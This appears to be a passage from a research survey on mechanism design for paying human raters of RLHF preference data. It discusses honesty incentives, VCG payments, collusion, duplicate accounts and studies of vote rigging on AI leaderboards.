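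*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that when raters have more than one signal to choose from, no universal peer-prediction scheme can make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone in every setting. Developers can add occasional checks against the truth, but if all the other raters report an easier signal, the checks have to outweigh the agreement payments a rater would lose by being honest. If developers base payment on the checks alone, they only have to make effort worthwhile for each rater individually, and they need fewer checks.

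In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan aim to handle effort and honesty together for pairwise labels. In their model, the developer pays a rater who chooses both how hard to work and whether to tell the truth, under the same assumptions as ordinary reward modelling. They want a payment with three properties: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, which concerns outcomes where raters label without information; ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility, a version of honesty as an equilibrium; and Effort Competitiveness. They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three. The paper reports no numerical results.

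### Expert checks and repeated questions

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, ask how many labels a company has to check before it can tell whether a rater is paying attention. In their model a rater considers each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. An expert who labels the same pair agrees with her with probability

$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where c is large if the rater and the expert both have clear preferences and lean the same way. On a pair that divides people 90 to 10, c is 0.64, and a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 82 per cent of the time. On a pair that divides them 60 to 40, c is only 0.04, and she agrees 52 per cent of the time, barely more than a coin would.

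Real datasets contain many close pairs. On three of the four datasets the researchers examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to bring the error down to a reasonable level. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a large part of her work, and the company might as well hire the expert to do the labelling.

Their alternative is to show the rater some pairs twice. An attentive rater contradicts herself with probability δ/2, so 1 - δ replaces c in the formula. If δ is 0.1, she agrees with herself 95 per cent of the time, however divided other people are. With η at 0.9, one repeated pair then provides as much information about her effort, by the researchers' measure, as roughly 1,500 expert checks on pairs that divide people 60 to 40.

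But paying for consistency also rewards a rater who always chooses the longer answer, and it penalises honest labels as Landolt and colleagues define them. A rater who values A at $1 more than B, and so chooses it 73 per cent of the time, makes the same choice on only 61 per cent of repeats. She could earn more by exaggerating and always choosing A. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A consistency bonus could therefore change whose opinions count, as well as how carefully people read.

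### Bonus contracts and known answers

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare two ways to turn such checks into pay. A binary contract adds a fixed bonus if the rater passes a threshold, such as 90 consistent answers out of 100. A linear contract pays in proportion to her average score. Because the company can't observe her effort and sees only n checks, it does worse than with perfect monitoring. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the binary contract and 1/n with the linear one, and no other contract improves on the linear rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44 per cent of its former size under a binary contract and 25 per cent under a linear one.

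The binary contract improves slowly because, as the checks become more accurate, the rater can reduce her effort until she expects to clear the threshold by only a small margin. Some risk of missing the bonus therefore remains. The analysis assumes that raters dislike risk and that the company has to compensate them for it.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, check raters' work with hidden questions that have known answers. These questions need clear answers, because a wrong label might otherwise only reflect a different opinion. They also need to look like the rest of the task, or raters could save their effort for them. To find candidates, the researchers run a reward model over the data and take the pairs it labels with the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the existing labels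 on more than 90 per cent of the top tenth of pairs by confidence.

They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked each to pick the safer answer in nine pairs. Everyone got £1, plus £0.50 for answering two check questions correctly. Half of them got ordinary pairs with clear answers as checks. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

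| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden known answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Hidden questions separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better, but the 11-point gap is less than one question out of seven, and each group had only 45 people. The trial also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone work harder, because everyone could earn it. The researchers picked the other seven pairs for their clear answers, so the results provide little evidence about close calls, where a rater's own preference matters most.

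### Buying answers at auction

*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) applies a Vickrey-style auction to preference data, but its bidders supply the answers. Four language models each answer a prompt and declare the quality of their answer, which Zhang and Duan equate with its length. The developer takes the two longest answers and pays both suppliers according to the length of the second longest.

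A correct auction of this kind would reveal how much a supplier needs to be paid for an answer, but not which answer anybody prefers. If a rater offered to label pairs for 30 cents each, an auction could test whether she would accept 20, but she could still mark either answer, regardless of which she preferred. *VickreyFeedback* takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings and uses no human raters.

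The payment rule doesn't make truthfulness the best strategy for suppliers either. If the responses are 400, 300, 200 and 100 tokens long, both winners get paid for 300 tokens. The supplier of the 300-token response could pad it to 390 tokens and get paid for 390, which is profitable if padding costs less than the price per token. An auction with two winners normally avoids this by basing the price on the best losing bid.

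The simulation assumed honest suppliers and used GPT-4's ratings as their bids. On the full dataset, a model trained on the auctioned pairs, with extra weight on pairs whose ratings differed most, won half its comparisons against a model trained on the ordinary pairs. The auctioned pairs cost more each, but gave better results for the money when the budget was small. These results are evidence about which answers to buy, but they don't test whether raters are honest about them.

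### When a stake is worth more than the bonus

Agreement payments assume that raters want only the money. Chen and colleagues state openly that their raters have no wish to distort the ranking. If a rater does have a stake, she compares what she gains by moving the policy with the bonus she expects to lose. She misreports if

$$S\,\Delta p > b\,(2q - 1)$$

where S is her stake in one answer over the other, Δp is how far a false label moves the policy, b is the bonus for agreeing with a peer, and q is the chance that the peer gives the label she honestly would.

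Suppose a pair has 100 labels, 70 for B and 30 for A. With λ at 1 and a starting model that gives each answer half the time, the trained policy gives A 30 per cent of the time. One rater thinks B is better but would profit if the model gave A. Switching her label raises A's share to 31 per cent. With a bonus of 10 cents, she expects 7 cents for marking B and 3 cents for marking A, so lying costs her 4 cents and gains her 1 per cent of her stake. She lies if her stake is above $4. To keep a rater with a $1,000 stake honest, the developers would have to offer a bonus of more than $25 per label.

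A larger pool helps, because with 10,000 labels on the pair, the 10-cent bonus is enough to deter lying for any stake up to about $400. But a label also affects the scores of answers that nobody compared, so a rater who cares about the model's behaviour on a whole subject gains more from each lie than this calculation assumes. Known-answer questions deter her even less, because she can answer the clear ones correctly, collect the bonus and misreport only the close calls.

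Adding an agreement bonus to VCG payments to get both effort and honesty would probably fail for raters with minority tastes, because they lose so little under VCG by telling small lies. In the pool of 1,000, a rater with a $10 stake who hides it completely loses 1.25 cents, while the agreement bonus in the last example pays 4 cents more for each label that follows the majority. Known-answer questions work better with VCG, as long as developers leave them out of both the training data and the charges. The bonus then depends only on labels that can't affect the policy, so it gives a rater no reason to change what she says about the contested pairs.

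## When one rater's labels change the estimate of another's values

The proof that VCG payments are truthful assumes that the other raters' values stay fixed when one rater changes her report. That assumption fails if she knows something that affects what a policy is worth to the others, or if the developers use her labels to estimate the others' values.

### A fact that only one rater knows

In the example with raters A, B and C, policy Y wins and A pays $2, because B and C together get $9 from Y and would get $11 from Z. Suppose Z might contain an error, such as wrong legal advice, that would cut its value to C from $6 to $3. Only A can tell whether it does, and it doesn't. If A says that Z contains the error and the developers believe her, they will estimate that Z is worth $8 to B and C together. Y still wins, but A now pays nothing, because Y also appears to be the best policy for B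 and C.

The third line of the proof assumes that A can't change M, the best total the others could have had without her. Here her lie about Z lowers M from $11 to $9.

This lie hurts only the developers, because the raters get Y either way. But suppose Y is worth $1.50 to A instead of $4. Z is then the efficient choice, with a total value of $11 to Y's $10.50, but it is worth nothing to A. If she claims the error, Y is chosen, she gains $1.50 without paying anything, and B and C lose $2 between them.

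The developers could ignore what A knows and ask her only about her own values. She would have no reason to lie, but if Z contained the error, they would still choose it and get a total of $8 instead of $10.50.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove that no payment rule can solve this problem if people report only once, before the decision. Their Theorem 4.2 covers information that matters to others but not to the person who has it. Once B's and C's reports are fixed, any payment rule gives A a price for each policy. If Y costs her $2 more than Z, she will report whatever gets her Y when Y is worth over $2 more to her than Z, and whatever gets her Z when it is worth less than that. Her knowledge of the error can affect her choice only when the difference is exactly $2, where she doesn't care which policy wins. But the efficient choice between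 Y and Z depends on the error whenever Y is worth between $1 and $2 more to her. The theorem rules out even efficient rules under which honesty is best on average when everyone else is honest, which is a weaker requirement than honesty being a dominant strategy.

A will often care about the errors she can detect. Jehiel and Moldovanu's Theorem 4.4 covers this case, where A has one piece of information about each policy and it affects everyone's values. Suppose an extra unit of accuracy is worth $1 to A in either policy, but $3 to the whole group in Y and $2 in Z. A values a unit in Y the same as a unit in Z, while the group values two units in Y the same as three in Z. An efficient rule can exist only if A would trade accuracy in one policy for accuracy in the other at the same rate as the group. The rates match if values are private or if A's information affects everyone equally, but for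 almost no other set of values. In one of their examples, even a very small effect on other people makes exact efficiency impossible, though the loss would presumably be small too.

There is an exception for people whose private information amounts to a single number. *Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) extends the VCG payment to this case, but still requires a condition on how a person's information affects her own value compared with the total value. *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2003) gives an example where this condition fails. Two firms want to drill on the same land, and only the first knows how much oil there is. With θ units of oil, the land is worth 2θ to the first firm and 4θ - 2 to the second. The first firm should therefore get the land only when θ is below 1, but it is willing to pay more as θ rises.

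Chung and Ely (2019) point out in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that honesty is generally no longer a dominant strategy, even where an extended VCG payment works. The exception is also unlikely to apply to raters, because what a rater likes and what she knows are at least two separate pieces of information.

Honest labels are easier to get when several raters can check the same fact. Jehiel and Moldovanu assume that each person's information is statistically independent of everyone else's, and call this their most restrictive assumption. If ten raters can check Z, the developers can compare A's claim with nine others. McLean and Postlewaite show that small extra payments can restore honesty when each person is "informationally small", which roughly means that her information adds little to what the others know together. That condition probably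 fits plain factual mistakes better than errors only a specialist would notice.

### Paying after the raters have used the model

Mezzetti's remedy is to ask people twice. They first report what they know, and the planner makes the decision. After experiencing the outcome, they report what it was worth to them. Each person then receives the total value the others report in the second stage, minus an amount she can't influence.

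That amount can't be the usual M, because M depends on what A reports about Z. The developers could instead use the highest total they would expect for B and C without hearing from A. If they think there is a 50% chance of the error, that total is $9.50, from Z. The table shows what A gets when Y is worth $1.50 to her and Z is sound.

| A's claim about Z | Policy chosen | B and C's later total | Payment to A | A's well-being |
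|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (true) | Z | 11 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Contains the error (false) | Y | 9 | -0.50 | 1.00 |

If Y is worth $4 to her, as in the original example, she pays 50 cents whether or not she lies, so lying no longer saves her $2.

The two-stage payment also encourages people to gather the right amount of information beforehand. Bergemann and Välimäki had found that payments based on a single report generally can't do this in this setting. But the guarantee of honesty is weaker than VCG's. A does best by being honest if she expects B and C to be honest later. C's payment doesn't depend on her later report, so she has no reason to lie in it, but also no reason to think about it carefully.

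Hired raters may never use the model or even learn whose it is, so it would be hard to get these later reports from them. Developers would also have to hold back part of the raters' pay until after the release. The scheme suits raters who are also users, such as drivers who give feedback on a navigation app, since the app could measure their travel times itself. Other users could compare the new model with the old one to show how much better off they were. That is enough because A's claim about Z can't change what the old model was worth to them.

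Mezzetti notes that the later reports only need to be right on average if people are risk-neutral. Hidden errors are more of a problem because they bias the reports in one direction. If C follows wrong legal advice and finds out only years later, her report soon after the release will be too high, and A will be paid for value that C never received. C would also have a reason to distort her report if the developers used it to train their next model.

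A simpler solution is sometimes to have A show C the error before C labels anything. C's labels would then take the error into account, and A couldn't point to one that didn't exist. But a rater who preferred Z could still keep quiet about a real error.

### Paying an adviser who has a stake

Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and use a suitable method for each. They could ask A what she wants and, separately, how likely Z is to contain an error. For the second question, they could use a scoring rule, which pays her more the closer her forecast is to the outcome. For example, they might pay $10 minus $10 times the squared gap between her forecast and the outcome, counting an error as 1 and no error as 0. Her expected pay is then highest if she reports the probability she believes.

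That works only if she doesn't care what the developers do with her forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. The mayor consults a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

A is in the same position if Y is worth $1.50 to her. The developers should choose Y when the chance of an error in Z is above one in six. If A believes the chance is 10 per cent but reports 17 per cent so that they choose Y, she loses about 5 cents in expected score and gains $1.50. To deter her with the score alone, the developers would have to raise the top payment from $10 to over $300, and higher if her true belief were closer to the threshold.

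Boutilier instead subtracts the expert's stake from the score:

$$C(p, x) = S(p, x) - b(\pi_p, x)$$

Here p is her forecast, x is what turns out to be true, S is any scoring rule that rewards honesty, and b is the value to her of the policy chosen based on her forecast. In the example, the developers deduct $1.50 if they choose Y and nothing if they choose Z. Lying then costs A 5 cents and gains her nothing. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty best for such an expert has this form.

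The expert doesn't need to know how the developers will use her forecast. They can announce the scoring rule and promise to deduct her stake in whatever they choose. Keeping their decision rule secret without deducting her stake weakens her incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

The developers do have to know what each policy is worth to A, both with and without an error in Z if that affects its worth to her. If they know each value only to within a range of width δ, she can gain up to 2δ by lying, or up to δ if they always take the same point in each range, such as the bottom. Suppose they know that Y is worth between $1 and $2 to A, and deduct $1. She still gains about 45 cents by reporting 17 per cent. Such lies do little harm, because she is most tempted to lie when the decision is close. At a 10 per cent chance of error, Z has an expected total of $10.70, so wrongly choosing Y costs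 the group 20 cents.

The developers can't learn her stake by asking her or by fitting her preference labels, because she would then understate how much she wants Y so that her deduction is smaller. VCG avoids this problem by basing her charge on the other raters' values. Boutilier's method is therefore best for stakes that the developers can observe directly, such as shares in a company that the model might recommend. The developers also have to find out whether Z contained the error, even if they never release Z.

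An expert may also prefer to say nothing if she thinks silence will lead to the policy she likes. The developers may have to offer her as much as her whole stake to prevent this. The subsidy generally grows in proportion to the number of experts. Boutilier advises choosing experts whose interests match the decision-maker's or whose stakes are comparatively small. For a labelling job, it would usually be cheaper to give the factual question to someone who doesn't care whether Y or Z wins.

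### One reward model for everybody

If the developers estimate C's values partly from A's labels, A can lower her charge without claiming any facts. If they used one reward model for everyone's values, as in ordinary RLHF, the raters would all appear to want the same thing. The policy with the highest total would also look best for any group of them, so nobody would pay a charge, and A could exaggerate her liking for X until it won.

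Developers with few labels per rater might compromise by mixing each rater's own estimated values with the average for all raters. The table shows what happens to A in the original example, where Y is worth $4 to her, if nobody can claim more than $20 for a policy.

| Share of each estimate taken from the average | A's charge if honest | A's best lie | Her gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | None | 0.00 |
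| 20% | 1.33 | Y is worth $14 | 1.33 |
| 100% | 0.00 | X is worth $14 | 6.00 |

With a share of 20 per cent and honest labels, B and C's estimated values total $8.93 for Y and $10.27 for Z. If A labels as if Y were worth $14 to her, she raises the estimated value of Y to B and to C by 67 cents each. Their total for Y then also comes to $10.27, so she pays nothing.

Adding more raters doesn't solve the problem, because one rater's labels then change each of the other estimates less but change more of them. Suppose many raters share one model, there are two possible answers, and the developers use a KL penalty. If a share s of each rater's estimate comes from the average, the developers attribute that share of any one rater's exaggeration to the others. She still moves the policy as far as before, but her charge is only (1 - s)² of what it should be. She does best by exaggerating her values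 by a factor of about 1/(1 - s)², which is 1.56 for a share of 20 per cent and 4 for a half.

Landolt and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating each rater's values separately. Their proof can cancel the others' best total because that total is "independent from agent i's feedback". With shared estimates, one rater's labels can change both this total and the others' estimated value for a given policy, so neither cancels. If her labels can change the others' estimated total for any policy by at most Δ, the same steps limit her gain from lying to ε + 2Δ instead of ε, where ε is the error in the estimate of her own values.

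### Saving labels without reopening the problem

Estimating each rater's values separately takes many more labels. Park and colleagues show how much developers can save by using all the labels together to learn a common representation, a short list of features on which each rater has her own weights. Suppose a language model provides 4,096 features, the developers reduce them to 5, and there are 1,000 raters. With linear features, separate models need about 4.1 million weights, while the shared version needs 25,480, or about 25 per rater. For this saving, the raters' tastes must vary enough to reveal every feature. Each rater must also supply enough labels to fit her own five weights, which Park and colleagues prove is unavoidable.

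When raters share a learned representation, A can indirectly change C's estimated values. If A labels as though Z were careless, Z may be represented as less careful in the learned features. Because C likes careful answers, her estimated value for Z could then fall from $6 to $3, just as if the developers had believed in the error. The change would be smaller if C had labelled many pairs involving Z, but developers share features because each rater has labelled so few pairs.

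Park and colleagues say that their charge for pooled opinions has a counterpart for combining reward models. But their method for combining reward models uses a representation learned from every rater's labels, so a developer who calculated charges from its estimates would lose the guarantee of truthfulness.

One possible repair is to refit the shared model without A's labels before estimating B's and C's values. Nothing A does could then change M. But the fourth line of the proof requires the chosen policy to maximise A's estimated value plus those same estimates for B and C. For the proof to hold for C too, the policy would have to maximise a different sum, with A's and B's values estimated without C's labels. One policy can't generally maximise all these sums at once, so some raters could still gain by lying.

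Using two groups of raters would be safer. Park and colleagues describe how to add a new user by freezing the learned features and fitting only her weights. Developers could learn the features from the first group, freeze them, and use only the second group's labels for the values and charges. Nobody in the second group could change the estimate of anyone else's values, so the proof would hold for them, apart from errors in the features and weights. With five features, a few thousand comparisons per rater might be enough.

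The first group would still influence the features without paying for it, so the developers should choose people who don't care how the model turns out. Alternatively, they could use old labels from people who didn't know what the labels would be used for. If the developers plan to use the second group's labels to relearn the features for their next model, those raters will again have a reason to misreport.

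## Groups of raters acting together and raters with several accounts

The proof that VCG payments make truthful reporting optimal covers only one rater changing one report. It doesn't cover two raters who coordinate their reports or one rater who controls two accounts. The table shows what raters can gain in these two ways in the original example with raters A, B and C, where Y is the efficient policy. All amounts are in dollars.

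| Reports | Policy chosen | A's net gain | B's net gain | C's net gain | Total value | Total charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | Y | 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| B alone reports 20 for Z | Z | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| B and C each report 20 for Z | Z | 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| A reports 20 for X and 0 for the rest, from one account | X | -1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| A reports the same from two accounts | X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

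B's charge depends on what the developers would have chosen without her. Once C has reported $20 for Z, Z beats X by $20 to $10 even without B's report, so B seems not to have changed the outcome and pays nothing. C pays nothing for the same reason. Together, B and C raise their net gain from $6 to $11, while the total value falls from $13 to $11. Neither of A's two accounts pays anything either, because each one alone gives X $20 against $11 for Z.

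B and C's agreement is fragile. If C reports honestly after B has inflated her report, C still gets Z for free, but B has to pay $4. Honesty is a dominant strategy for each of them, so a rater who doubts her partner should report honestly. B and C also need to know roughly how much X is worth to A. If it were worth $30 to her, Z would still win, but B and C would each pay $10 for a policy worth only $5 or $6 to them. A doesn't depend on a partner because she controls her second account herself.

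### What a group can gain

Green and Laffont prove that no payment rule removes this problem while keeping the efficient choice. Their theorem concerns a project that a government either accepts or rejects, where people may place any value on it. If a mechanism always decides efficiently and makes honesty a dominant strategy for individuals, it can't also make honesty a dominant strategy for groups of any given size, even pairs.

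The exception is when the developers know who is acting together, because they can then treat each group as one participant. B and C would count as a single rater who values X, Y and Z at $0, $9 and $11. This combined rater would pay $6 for Y and could not gain by lying. But B and C pay only $3 between them when the developers treat them separately, so they have no reason to admit they are a group.

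Green and Laffont also work out that, in a large population, each member of a colluding group of n should report about n times the group's average true value. In the earlier pool of 1,000 raters, suppose ten raters each value answer 1 at $10 more than answer 2, and the others are evenly divided. If the ten are honest, the policy gives answer 1 with probability 52.5 per cent, and each of them nets 24 cents. If each reports $100 instead, the probability rises to 73 per cent, and each pays $1.00 and nets $1.31. A rater who reported $100 alone would lose $1.00.

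These gains shrink as the population grows. Green and Laffont show that in a large enough population, almost certainly no group smaller than the sixth root of the population could gain more than a trivial amount per member. The sixth root of a million is 10, and that of 1,000 is about 3, so even if the result held for a few hundred raters, it would cover only pairs. It also assumes that people's values are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. Raters who share an employer or a profession may well want similar things, in which case their values would not be independent.

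Green and Laffont argue informally that members of larger groups would be tempted to free-ride, that their agreements would be hard to enforce, and that huge exaggerations would be easy to spot. They wrote in 1979, before online forums made it much easier for strangers to coordinate.

### What extra accounts can gain

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied bidders who use several names, such as extra email addresses. In one of their examples, a bidder values each of two goods at $7, and a rival offers $12 for the pair. The bidder pays $12 for both goods if she bids under one name, but $10 ($5 each) if she bids for each good under a different name. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for several goods can always be efficient and also make honest bidding under one name the best strategy.

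They also identify a case in which VCG is safe. Let U(S) be the highest total value that a set of bidders S can reach. VCG gives no reason to use extra names if, for any set S contained in a larger set T, and any further bidder i,

$$U(T \cup \{i\}) - U(T) \le U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)$$

This means that a newcomer adds less when more bidders are already present, and it has to hold for reported values as well as true ones. It holds, for example, when the goods are substitutes, because a newcomer then mostly competes with existing bidders. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives a related condition, based on how much extra goods are worth to the other bidders combined.

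Raters who share one model easily violate Yokoo and colleagues' condition, because two like-minded raters can change a decision that neither could change alone. In the example, adding C leaves the best total for A alone at $10 but raises the best total for A and B by $3. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) reports a similar failure for a shared good from which non-payers can be excluded. VCG is truthful there if each person has only one identity, but not if people can create more.

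A can even profit from a second account without exaggerating. Suppose she splits her true values evenly between the two accounts, so that each reports $5 for X, $2 for Y and nothing for Z. Y still wins, but neither account alone changes the decision, so her charge falls from $2 to zero. This costs the developers $2 and does no other harm.

In the pool of 1,000, a rater with a $10 stake does best to report that full stake from every account. With ten accounts she moves the policy ten times as far as with one, and her net gain rises from 1.25 cents to 12.5 cents. Each report looks ordinary because an honest rater with her tastes would send the same one. If the developers also pay a flat wage per account, she collects ten wages, but she also has to do the labelling for all ten accounts.

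A mechanism that is immune to false names can lose much of the total value. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, any such auction for m items achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the best total value in the worst case, which is a fifth for nine items. Some studies find that ordinary VCG still performs fairly well when people use false names, but *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) notes that many of these findings assume that nobody bids more than an item is worth to them. Rater A breaks this assumption when she reports $20 for a policy worth $10 to her.

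### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards offer some evidence of how far coordinated labels can move a ranking. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models.

Many people have a stake in the leaderboard's ranking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Outsiders can also bet on the ranking. Struct lists a bet on whether the French company Mistral would own the top-ranked model at the end of January 2026, with 517 traders and a volume of $266,000.

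Three groups of researchers simulated coordinated voting on past votes, without changing the live ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that 3,127 more votes could lift the fifth-placed model, which already had 47,703, to first place. A model in 129th place needed 381 votes to rise four places. Hiding the models' names offered little protection, because the researchers could usually tell with about 95 per cent accuracy whether an answer came from the model they wanted to promote.

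Random pairing slowed the simulated voters down. They needed about 206,000 visits to cast those 3,127 votes, because the model they favoured seldom appeared. But Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that votes on other pairs can also help a favoured model, since the Bradley-Terry model links all the models' scores. With this method, hundreds of votes were enough to improve a model's rank in a dataset of 1.7 million.

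*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10 per cent more votes raised some models by up to 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than ten. A rise of two or three places typically took less than 2 per cent more votes. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the same rise on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has 5 million votes, would typically take fewer than about 100,000 added votes.

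These studies measure what coordinated voters could do, not how often anyone does it. Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues, however, cite evidence from real elections. Bradley-Terry scores behave like the Borda count, which gives candidates points for each place in a voter's ranking. Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, and researchers have documented effective strategic voting there. The same tactics seem to work far less well in Nauru, which gives lower places much less weight.

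Leaderboard voters pay no charges, and VCG charges would probably not deter a large coordinated group. One vote among a million hardly changes the ranking, so each voter's charge would be close to zero even if the group decided which model came first.

### Shared employers and online forums

A labelling vendor could enforce an agreement like B and C's, which is otherwise fragile, because it can tell all its raters how to label and stop giving work to those who refuse. It may also have its own stake, such as pleasing a client who uses the model. Developers who buy from several vendors could treat each vendor's workforce as one participant, as Green and Laffont suggest for known groups.

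This would weaken the incentive to report honestly for raters who are not acting together. Suppose B and C work for the same vendor but make their own decisions, and the developers split their joint charge equally. If both are honest, each pays $3 for Y, which leaves C with no net gain. If C reports $9 for Z instead of $6, Z wins. Each then pays $5 and C nets $1, so the joint charge gives her a reason to lie even without coordinating with B.

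Forums help raters at different firms find each other, but the raters still have to know what to agree on. Developers can make coordination harder by hiding whose model the labels will train and which policies are under consideration. The leaderboard studies suggest that raters may be able to guess whose model it is from the answers. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest raters to judge what a policy would be worth to them.

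### Random selection and identity checks

Giving raters random pairs is only a partial defence, for the reason Min and colleagues found. If developers estimate each rater's values from known features, B and C can both exaggerate how much they like the same feature without seeing the same answers.

Choosing the raters at random works better against small groups. If developers draw 100 raters from 10,000, a group of 20, or one person with 20 accounts, has less than a 2 per cent chance of getting two or more places on the panel. But a group that makes up a fifth of the pool will make up about a fifth of the panel, and each member on the panel will have more influence than in the full pool. Random selection also makes the total less accurate. If raters' values for the difference between two policies have a standard deviation of $10, the average on a panel of 100 will typically be off by about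 $1, and the developers may choose the worse policy when the true gap is small.

Identity checks deal directly with duplicate accounts. Huang and colleagues estimate that manipulating the leaderboard would cost about $440 without defences. Requiring a login linked to a phone number or social media profile adds a cost for every account, but most honest users already have such a login. Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they are not anonymous. Raters might hide unpopular preferences, and people who couldn't or wouldn't prove their identity would not be counted in the total that the developers are trying to maximise.

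Checks don't stop separate people from cooperating. Yokoo and colleagues describe an auction in which nobody gains from using a false name, but two real bidders can each raise their net gain from $2 to $10 by understating what they would pay for one of the goods. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could hire many real users.

Limiting each account's activity forces a cheat to open more accounts, but it also restricts honest raters. Huang and colleagues mention the median user's activity as a possible limit, which would affect about half of honest users. In Landolt and colleagues' scheme, halving the number of comparisons per rater would raise the estimation error, and therefore the possible gain from lying, by about 40 per cent.

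Developers can also look for suspicious voting patterns. Huang and colleagues' test compares each user's votes with those of typical users, and it caught simulated attackers who voted at random on models they didn't care about. Attackers who copied the public ranking for those votes were not caught. Publishing a slightly false ranking exposed them, but made the leaderboard less accurate. For preference labels, such a test would also flag honest raters with unusual tastes. If they lost work for being flagged, they would have a reason to imitate the majority.

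### Caps on reported values

Some of the schemes already include a cap, which may seem the obvious way to deal with a rater who reports $20 for a policy worth $5 to her. Landolt and colleagues limit how far two policies can differ in value, and Sun and colleagues set a public upper limit on the size a group can report.

In the example, a cap of $10 would leave every honest report unchanged, but B and C could still each report $10 for Z and pay nothing. A would pay $1 on each of her two accounts, which would cut her net gain from $10 to $8. With a third account, she would again pay nothing.

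A lower cap would weaken groups and duplicate accounts, but it would also distort honest reports. Suppose X is really worth $14 to A, so that X is the efficient policy by 14 to 13, and the cap is $12. If A reports as honestly as the cap allows, Y wins and she nets $2. If she also understates the value of Y, reporting $2 instead of $4, X wins, and she pays $11 and nets $3. The cap therefore makes misreporting Y more profitable than honesty, even for a rater with one account and no partners.

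## Wrong preference models, wrong units and a deployed model that differs from the priced one

A rater who labels honestly can also lose money because the developers misread her labels. They need values in dollars to calculate VCG payments, but a rater's choices show only how large a difference in value is relative to the randomness in her choices. The earlier examples avoided this problem by assuming that when one option is worth $1 more to a rater than the other, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time, whoever she is.

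Landolt and colleagues make the same assumption in their main results. They relax it in an appendix, where each rater i has her own level of consistency βᵢ:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[v_i(\pi) - v_i(\pi')]\big)$$

A rater with a β of 2 who values one policy at $1 more than another chooses it 88 per cent of the time. A rater with a β of 1 who values it at $2 more chooses it equally often, so nobody could tell the two raters apart by their labels.

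Suppose A has a β of 2 and the developers assume it is 1. Her estimated values then come out doubled.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's real values | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| A's estimated values | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| B and C together | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| Real total | 10 | 13 | 11 |

X wins, and A pays the $11 that B and C could have had from Z. She values X at only $10, so she loses $1 instead of gaining $2 from Y. She could have avoided this by clicking more randomly, as if each policy were worth half as much to her. Unlike a chance error, this is one she could predict, because she may well know that she is more decisive than most people.

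Getting a rater's scale wrong never helps her, because VCG already gives her the best result when the developers know her true values. If C were the one with a β of 2, Z would win by 17 to 16, and C would pay $5 and net $1 instead of $3. Raters therefore have a reason to help the developers find the right scale.

### Finding the scale with money

Landolt and colleagues suggest offering a rater the same option twice with different pay. Only the money differs, so the chance that she takes the better-paid version depends on β alone. If rater A takes an extra dollar 88 per cent of the time, her β is 2, and the developers can halve her estimated values.

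With a β of 1 and 100 such questions, the estimate of β has a standard error of about 0.23. That would usually be good enough in the example, where Y wins as long as A's estimated values are between half and one and a half times their true size. But an error in the scale matters more when the stakes are higher, because a 10 per cent error misjudges a $6 difference by 60 cents and a $600 difference by $60. The error grows in proportion to 1/β, so the method works worst for raters who choose almost at random.

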